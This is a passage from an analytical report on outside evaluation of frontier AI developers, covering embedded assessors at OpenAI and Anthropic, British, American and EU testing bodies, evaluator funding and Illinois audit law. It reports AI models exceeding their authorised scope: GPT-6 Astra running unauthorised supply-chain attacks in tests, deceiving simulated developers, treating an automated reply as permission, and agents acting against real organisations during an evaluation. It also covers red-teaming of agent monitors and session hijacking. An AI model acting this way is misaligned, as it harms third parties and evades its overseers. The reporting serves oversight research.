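The same principle applies to Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

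Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a faulty update stopped a monitor from checking OpenAI's coding agents for nine days, and that nobody later reviewed what the agents had done. This is a defeater for the claim about internal use, because OpenAI can't know that no model attempted subversion during that time. If Apollo has the monitoring records for those days and can see the gap, it can publish the finding whatever OpenAI says. But if the nine days fall outside the agreed period, or the broken monitor kept producing normal-looking entries, Apollo has only the engineer's word as evidence.

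OpenAI declines to attest, perhaps because another employee remembers the episode differently. Apollo can now report only that it asked for an attestation relevant to internal use and did not get one. Its readers can't tell whether the missing fact is a nine-day failure or a quibble over a date. Apollo had a specific objection, but outsiders see only a general remark about incomplete information, which they can't build on.

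There are decent reasons for some rule like this. Employees can be wrong, as Anthropic's staff were about the training of one of its models, and an official confirmation is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But a right of reply could achieve much of the same. If the engineer's account contained no secrets, Apollo could publish it, label it as unconfirmed and print OpenAI's denial beside it.

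The rule also makes it harder to protect a source. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If the list is short, a request to confirm something about a monitor may reveal who brought it up. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that if someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they hear informally. Still, an employee might well decide to say nothing after the October dismissals.

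### Measured against Altman's pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. An OpenAI employee can read the company's Slack and ask colleagues on other teams about recent problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of the assessors, "Nobody has access to internal Slack." She also told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. METR's team at Anthropic, by contrast, has access close to an employee's.

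Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. He is in a dispute with the company, but he had also been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and knew what outsiders had needed. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what it covers or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and thinks it chose credible partners, but he agrees that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord it had signed in September, without mentioning the earlier and stronger promise.

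OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects to deepen the relationships. It points out that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true, since training checkpoints and raw reasoning are more than many outside evaluators get. Even Transluce's six weeks are far longer than the two days OpenAI first planned for the Hugging Face investigators.

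The assessors accepted limited access partly because they considered the alternative worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore prefers limited access to training over generous access to a model that is about to be released. It still wants the same access as an employee and describes the pilot as an ambitious first step. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal.

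Transluce gives similar reasons. It will see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, and it can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The possibility of a second assessment gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

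## Government institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union

A government office could argue that a model is unsafe without taking the developer's money. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have an office that assesses the most capable AI models. The British and American offices test what developers agree to give them, while the EU's has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026.

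### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) within its science and technology ministry in 2023. The institute has no regulatory powers, so developers decide whether to let it test a model. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report syndicated in The Indian Express. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

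AISI tests models with and without their safeguards. It has run cyberattack tests on OpenAI models with the safeguards switched off, which shows what the models themselves can do. Its red team also attacks models with the safeguards on, and took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Another team attacks the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents, according to AISI's summaries of its work. This range of tests is useful for disputing a safety case that relies partly on the model's limits and partly on the company's precautions. But AISI's access can be brief, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

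About 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies work at AISI. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026, though it is not clear over how many years.

AISI has also worked on how to write a safety case. In August 2024, it set out a plan to produce "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, detailing the evidence each argument would need. Its partners included Redwood Research, Apollo Research and two developers. AISI later published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

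The plan also called for evidence against safety cases, including searches for counter-cases. According to the plan, a red team's failure to break a safety measure is reassuring only if there is good reason to think the team was capable and well motivated. AISI offered to attack the sketches informally, but it does not appear to have published a full counter-case against a developer's own safety case, though it has the skills to write one. After helping developers decide what a good safety case looks like, its staff may be slower to notice what the approach leaves out.

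### The report on GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026 AISI published a report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that contains the kind of evidence needed to argue that an AI system is unsafe. AISI tested the model before its public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The model had a security task with a limited scope, and AISI measured how often it attacked software outside that scope.

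GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra deceived simulated software developers to get harmful code into their projects.

Loose instructions might explain part of the 29.2%, so AISI reran the test with instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

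The model also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is strong evidence against a claim that the model reliably stays within its authorised task, but weaker evidence of hostile intent, because a model set on doing harm would have little reason to ask.

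AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have noticed signs that the setting wasn't real and behaved differently. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI judged it "possible" that the model would attempt the same attack outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block such attacks, so the result matters most where the model runs without them.

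Help Net Security's account of AISI's report mentions no conclusion about whether OpenAI should have released the model. Any such conclusion would have come late, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's public safety documentation, is dated 3 September, more than three weeks before the report. AISI shares its findings with developers, so OpenAI may have known them much earlier than the public did.

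AISI said that sandboxing and monitoring might be needed to prevent harm, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. It supplied the measurement but did not argue that the system was unsafe. To make that argument, someone else would have to say what rate of such attacks is tolerable and show that OpenAI's precautions do not bring the real rate below it.

The same is true of AISI's next big result. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

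AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other caveats, including that no security team was responding to the attacks and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a developer could hardly argue now that these models are safe because they can't carry out cyberattacks.

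Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, advised organisations, as potential victims, to reassess their defences. The press reports mention no request to OpenAI to withhold anything.

### Who decides what AISI publishes

The detailed terms on which developers give AISI their models do not appear to be public, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI could have removed anything from either report or whether a minister had to approve the reports. But AISI published results that made OpenAI's models look dangerous while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test its next model, which suggests that AISI has a good deal of freedom.

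During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security and, in October, published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack. AISI deserves credit for the disclosure, but the incident shows that a public evaluator testing dangerous abilities can create some of the risk it is trying to measure.

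AISI is more restrained about what should follow from its results. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that AISI was careful not to present its 2025 report on trends in AI as policy recommendations. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so she can raise a warning with the prime minister directly, which METR cannot do. But it would be awkward for AISI to argue publicly against a release that the prime minister had decided to tolerate.

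### The American centre

The Biden administration created AISI's American counterpart as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI's website has posts on both evaluations.

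Under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By the autumn of 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

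NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent institute, describes fairly deep access. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement calls CAISI industry's primary point of contact in the government and lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. It does not specify who may publish the results or what happens if a model does badly.

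CAISI's staff have found problems that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, they could take over the agent's session in about half of their attempts. Early access had helped CAISI understand how the system worked before it attacked the released version.

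CAISI has little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million, including a government loan, and says AISI has more than three times as many staff. That would mean CAISI has roughly 30 people. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

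It has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. A recent job at a developer is a fair reason to worry about an evaluator's independence. But Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and a director chosen for his distance from a company the administration dislikes is not independent either. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, stepped down about three months later.

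### Testing in secret

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. They also had it remove the announcement of the May agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI had not resumed publication in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

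At least one result did come out during that time. In July Britain's AISI posted on its website a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks. That finding was unlikely to upset an American developer, but one example can't show that officials were choosing which findings to allow.

The executive order asks companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but taking part is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its testing framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports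 that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information about the framework, but the administration declined to produce key documents.

Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra for this review and found the process "productive". Both governments therefore had a chance to examine the model, but only the British findings are public. Outsiders can't tell whether American officials have a strong argument that Astra is unsafe or found nothing new.

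Some secrecy makes sense when a test result could help an attacker, but it also means that an unsafety argument can succeed only by persuading the officials who read it. CAISI has a poor record of persuading them. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Senior officials and business leaders competed over the decision.

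Since then the White House has moved to control the centre more directly. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and more attention would do little for outsiders if the findings stayed secret.

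### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission and oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. An investigation of a model could go like this:

1. The Commission demands the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
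2. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives.
3. For the evaluation, the Commission requests access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a demand for information.

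The AI Office can use its own staff or have the Commission appoint outside experts, including members of a scientific panel that the Act creates. These experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. Accenture's team at Anthropic would probably not meet the independence requirement.

The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a statement with facts and reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This role is even closer to writing an unsafety argument. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer for its work. If an evaluation then raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission, unlike AISI or CAISI, can require the developer to reduce the risk and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

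It is not clear whether the AI Office has used its power to evaluate a model. A developer would have little reason to announce that it had received a demand from the office. The Act does not require the office to publish an evaluation, and officials must protect trade secrets. The EU has a stronger right to evidence than Britain or the United States, but the public might learn no more from an EU evaluation than from an American one.

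The power may also apply too late. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the office may struggle to demand a model that exists only inside a company, such as the main one in the attack on Hugging Face. AISI's experience with Mythos suggests that good relations can sometimes achieve more than a legal power. Anthropic gave AISI the model while keeping it from the general public, and gave it to no other government body outside the United States, so the AI Office did not get it. The EU could not yet enforce its power in April, but the power might not have covered the model anyway.

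### Independence from companies and ministers

Taxes fund all three bodies, so they avoid the problem of Gujarat's pollution auditors, who depended on the factories they audited for their fees. But their governments also want things from AI companies. Britain's October package combined AI security with economic growth, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises to "back British industry". OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits to a biosecurity initiative in the same package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits are not for AISI, but the government that accepts them also sets AISI's budget.

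In the EU, industrial policy could instead encourage the Commission to find American models unsafe. The Commission wants European AI companies to grow, and most of the leading models come from their American competitors. If the Commission found an American model unsafe, the developer could call the finding protectionist, even if the evidence was good. Involving experts from outside the Commission would make that charge less convincing, especially if they could publish their reasoning.

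Governments also have knowledge that private evaluators often lack. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon may require classified information. CAISI can call on specialists from across the federal government through a joint task force, and AISI works with Britain's security agencies. The public version of an argument that relies on classified information would have to leave out some of the best evidence, but a minister or a regulator could read the full version.

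Public bodies can also keep testing successive models. AISI had results for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it could show that the rate of unauthorised attacks had risen from zero with the former to 29.2% with the latter. An evaluator with a six-week contract at one developer would find such a comparison much harder to make. CAISI should have the same advantage, but frequent changes of leader make it harder to keep.

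Britain's October Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The outside team that examined the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and could study only the period the company chose. A government unit could take much longer, but without legal power to obtain logs, it will still see only the ones the developer chooses to share.

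## How much money, staff and time these teams have

Clymer and colleagues wanted the case against a model to get at least as much expert effort as the developer's safety case. It is hard to tell how far short current teams fall, because developers do not appear to publish what they spend on safety cases or risk reports. Anthropic spent about six months on its pilot sabotage report, but how much staff time went into it is not public.

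### Resources in each case

Outsiders know a little more about the teams that check these documents. METR's *Updates* describes one exercise in the table, from October 2026. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. "Unknown" in the table means nobody appears to have announced the figure.

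| Team and work | People | Time | Who pays the team | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's authors, pilot sabotage report | Unknown | About six months | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Three at the start, now unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Outside review of DeepMind's safety case | Six, one day a week | Three months | Unknown | Unknown |
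| METR, reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports | Unknown | About ten weeks for the first, two weeks for the original version of the second | METR's donors | Unknown |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Unknown | One-month assessment period, total time unknown | METR's donors | Use of four companies' internal models, amount unknown |
| METR and Redwood, attack on OpenAI's monitoring | Two | Three weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
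| METR's team on the Hugging Face incident | Three | Six days at OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI | About $400,000 of free credits |
| METR, acceleration at Anthropic | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time | Eleven weeks | METR's donors | Free tokens, amount unknown |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six | Unknown | METR's donors | Company hardware and internal tools |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown |
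| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Unknown | Supplied by OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unknown | Six weeks | No payment from OpenAI | OpenAI covers the cost |
| Britain's AISI | About 100 for all its work | Permanent, but under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | British government | Unknown |
| America's CAISI | Roughly 30 for all its work | Permanent | US government | Unknown |

Apollo's six people will put in 24 person-months if they all work full-time. METR's study of acceleration took about six person-months, and the DeepMind review took about four. The Hugging Face investigators spent less than one person-month at OpenAI.

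DeepMind's reviewers, who had the least access to evidence, also had little time. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, wants more embedded evaluators as the models become more capable, according to Global Security Mag. None of the published agreements appears to promise such an increase.

### METR's money

METR's finances are better documented than those of the other private evaluators. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. These commitments will fund incident investigations, risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and research on what AI agents can do, so only part of the money will pay for work on developers' safety arguments.

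These two figures are hard to compare because donors may spread their commitments over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an "annualized" $142 million, which makes sense only if METR can raise the same amount every six months.

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's share is more than its total contributions for the year, so some of the grant must count towards another year.

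METR's staff has grown more slowly than its fundraising. It had 20 employees in March 2024, about 30 in April 2026 and fewer than 50 that October. According to Business Standard, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. METR's *Careers* page offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but base salary excludes equity, which can be a large part of pay at an AI developer.

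Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how developers train their models. METR therefore needs people who understand current research, and the developers want to hire the same people. Competition for these people would also limit how quickly new funding could produce more arguments that AI systems are unsafe.

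### Free credits and donors' ties

Besides refusing payment for its assessments, METR cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier policy. In her appeal, Barnes was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

The free computing credits that METR accepts are worth a lot. In March 2026, thieves stole one of METR's access keys and used $600,000 of free credits in three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR did not notice at the time, partly because its own experiments use so much computing and partly because it had no bill to pay. The $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation equals about 3% of METR's contributions for all of 2024.

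According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR receives the credits in exchange for helping companies test their models. Unlike a fee, the credits can't be used to pay salaries, but a developer could still make METR's work harder by withdrawing them.

Donors could pay for computing instead. In July 2026, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, a separate $600,000 computing budget, according to Epoch AI's *Support us* page. METR would still depend on developers, though, because unreleased models are not for sale. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the model's developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone could download.

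METR's named donors include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Sijbrandij Foundation. Britain's AISI has also given it money, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that some of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

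In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose Anthropic shares help to fund the foundations behind it. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Forbes had earlier reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, and estimated the stake's value at $500 million in November 2025. Moskovitz says all their Anthropic shares are in their foundation and bring them no personal benefit.

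The link between those shares and METR is much less clear. Bass named Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and Coefficient Giving, which works closely with it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organisation. Neither organisation appears on METR's list of donors, but the list includes "many others" and pooled funds, which combine money from several sources.

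A commenter quoted by Protos also pointed out that Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. None of this shows that a donor has influenced a METR review. A full list of donors and amounts would let readers judge the risk of such influence. Epoch AI already publishes every donation of $70,000 or more.

### What more time can and cannot buy

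A simple model with invented numbers shows how access, time and the right to publish interact. Suppose a safety case contains many flaws, and a team tries to find them:

- *a* is the share of the flaws that the team's access allows it to see.
- *p* is the chance of finding any one visible flaw in a person-month of work.
- *m* is the number of person-months.
- *r* is the share of its findings that the team can publish.

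The chance of missing a visible flaw in one person-month is 1 − *p*. The chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)^*m*. On average, the share of all flaws that the team finds and publishes is therefore:

*a* × *r* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*)

Suppose *p* is 0.05 and both teams publish everything they find, so *r* is 1. An outside team that can see 30% of the flaws and works for 24 person-months finds about 71% of the flaws it can see, or 21% of the total. A team inside the company that can see 90% of the flaws but has only 4 person-months finds about 19% of the flaws it can see, or 17% of the total. The inside team finds nearly as many flaws in a sixth of the time because it can see three times as many.

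If the developer redacts half of the inside team's findings, *r* halves and so does the published share of the flaws, from 17% to about 8%. The inside team would then need more than 12 person-months to match the outside team's 21%, compared with just over 5 if it could publish everything.

Extra time helps the outside team less and less, because it can never find more than the 30% of flaws it can see. Doubling its work to 48 person-months raises the share it finds only from 21% to 27%. The DeepMind reviewers had limited access and about four person-months. With the invented values for *a* and *p*, a team in that position would find about 6% of the flaws.

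The formula assumes that each person-month brings a 5% chance of finding each visible flaw, regardless of what happened in earlier months, and that the developer's redactions are unrelated to which flaws the team finds. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and people with similar training tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the team had a 10% chance per person-month of finding each flaw in half of the visible flaws, and no chance of finding the rest. The average chance would still be 5%, but after 24 person-months the team would have found only 46% of the visible flaws instead of 71%.

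The assumption about redactions is also too generous. Thezvi reports that Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about acceleration. Counting published findings would understate that loss, because the formula gives a minor wording error the same weight as a serious gap.

### Who could pay

A developer can pay an evaluator directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture. This can fund a large team quickly, since developers have the money and the most urgent need for the work. But the evaluator may hope for another contract, a worry that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" The developer can also limit the number of hours it buys.

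An Illinois law may make direct payment common. From 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside compliance audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). That should give auditors a steady income, which could help them hire. It will not necessarily pay anyone to build an argument that a system is unsafe, because a company can comply with a rule while its model remains dangerous.

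Investors can also provide money up front. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will eventually want revenue, so it may face the same pressure from customers as any other firm that charges fees.

An evaluator funded by philanthropy doesn't need the developer's fees, but its donors can stop giving. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings cited in itbb's newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had to draw on its savings. The drop may look worse than it was if Redwood recorded a large multi-year grant in 2023, but an organisation with such irregular income can't safely promise to monitor a developer for five years.

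A team can also come to depend too much on one donor. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Grants this large make long projects possible, but Epoch AI would have trouble replacing them. Donors who share an outlook may favour some questions over others, even if they never interfere with a report.

A pooled fund could collect money from several developers and pay evaluators without letting any one company choose its own evaluator. Auditors in Gujarat became more truthful under a package of changes that included a central pool. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term. An unhappy developer could leave a voluntary pool. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but developers could still influence the work if they helped decide who received the money.

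A levy on revenue would grow with the industry. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1%, a developer with $500 million in revenue would contribute $500,000 a year, slightly more than the value of the credits used in the Hugging Face investigation. The largest developers have much more revenue, so the same rate could support a permanent team at each of them.

With public funding, developers don't pay evaluators, but evaluators depend on politicians instead. Public budgets also may not grow with the industry. CAISI, for example, received $10 million in each of three successive years. Governments can use the money to support private evaluators as well as their own institutes, as AISI has done with METR. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the policy group behind the proposal for licensed verifiers, says that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping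 stuff". Under a licensing system, evaluators could lose their licence for being too lenient, but developers would still pay them.

The parity that Clymer and colleagues proposed could apply to any of these sources. A regulator could set the budget for an unsafety argument as a share of what the developer spent on its safety case, so that one would rise with the other. Developers would have to disclose their costs under common rules, since otherwise they could record much of the safety work as ordinary research. If the developer also had to pay for the opposing team, it would have a reason to spend less on its own safety case. A minimum budget based on the company's size would reduce that incentive. Even so, METR's trouble with hiring suggests that equal spending would not immediately produce equal expertise.

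## Laws and standards on who may assess and with what access

An equal budget would be of little use to a team that the developer can keep out, and the private teams that saw inside information did so because a developer agreed. Some lawmakers now want to require outside checks or decide who is qualified to do them. Illinois and California passed laws on this in 2026, and the EU has a code of practice that developers can choose to sign.

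| Rule | Who chooses and pays | Guaranteed access | Who sees the results | What the assessor must examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The public gets a summary and a redacted report | Compliance |
| California SB 813, criteria for verifiers due by 2028 | Whoever wants an assessment; the assessed company may pay | None | No rule on publishing findings | No compulsory assessment |
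| California AB 1405, register of auditors from 2029 | Whoever wants an audit; the audited company may pay | None | The audited company | Compliance with state law |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer chooses; no rule on payment | Appropriate access, which the Code does not define | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | The model's dangers |

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

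The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in Gujarat did the same, which led to false pollution readings. The Act adds some protection, since neither side may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the audit is annual, and the Act does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor who was too critical the year before.

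The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for its duties, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. Those duties limit the access, and the main one is to report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The audit provision does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to fine-tune a model to test for a hidden ability would have to persuade the developer that a compliance check required it.

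The audit could go further because the same section of the Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. On a plain reading, an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has to ask whether the company's published safety claims are misleading, which is hard to do without looking for evidence against them. METR did something similar when it compared Anthropic's public and private statements about the pace of its research. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a merely weak safety case would probably pass. It won't be clear how auditors interpret this duty until they start work in 2028.

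The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. This is more transparent than METR's Frontier Risk Report, which left out some details without telling readers. However, the Act doesn't give the auditor an explicit right to dispute redactions in public, a right that METR's embedded team at Anthropic already has.

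State officials also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. The Act does exempt unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to have them sometimes.

Officials will also receive other evidence that a critic would want. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of any assessments they make of the risk from models they use internally. The Illinois General Assembly exempted both kinds of report from freedom of information requests, so an outside team can report an incident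 to the state but can't use such a request to read what the developer reported.

The Act's whistleblower section, like that of California's SB 53, does not cover safety staff who take a concern to an outside evaluator, even though Illinois requires the company to have an auditor.

The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the audit requirement, and would be negligible for the largest developers.

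### California's rules for auditors

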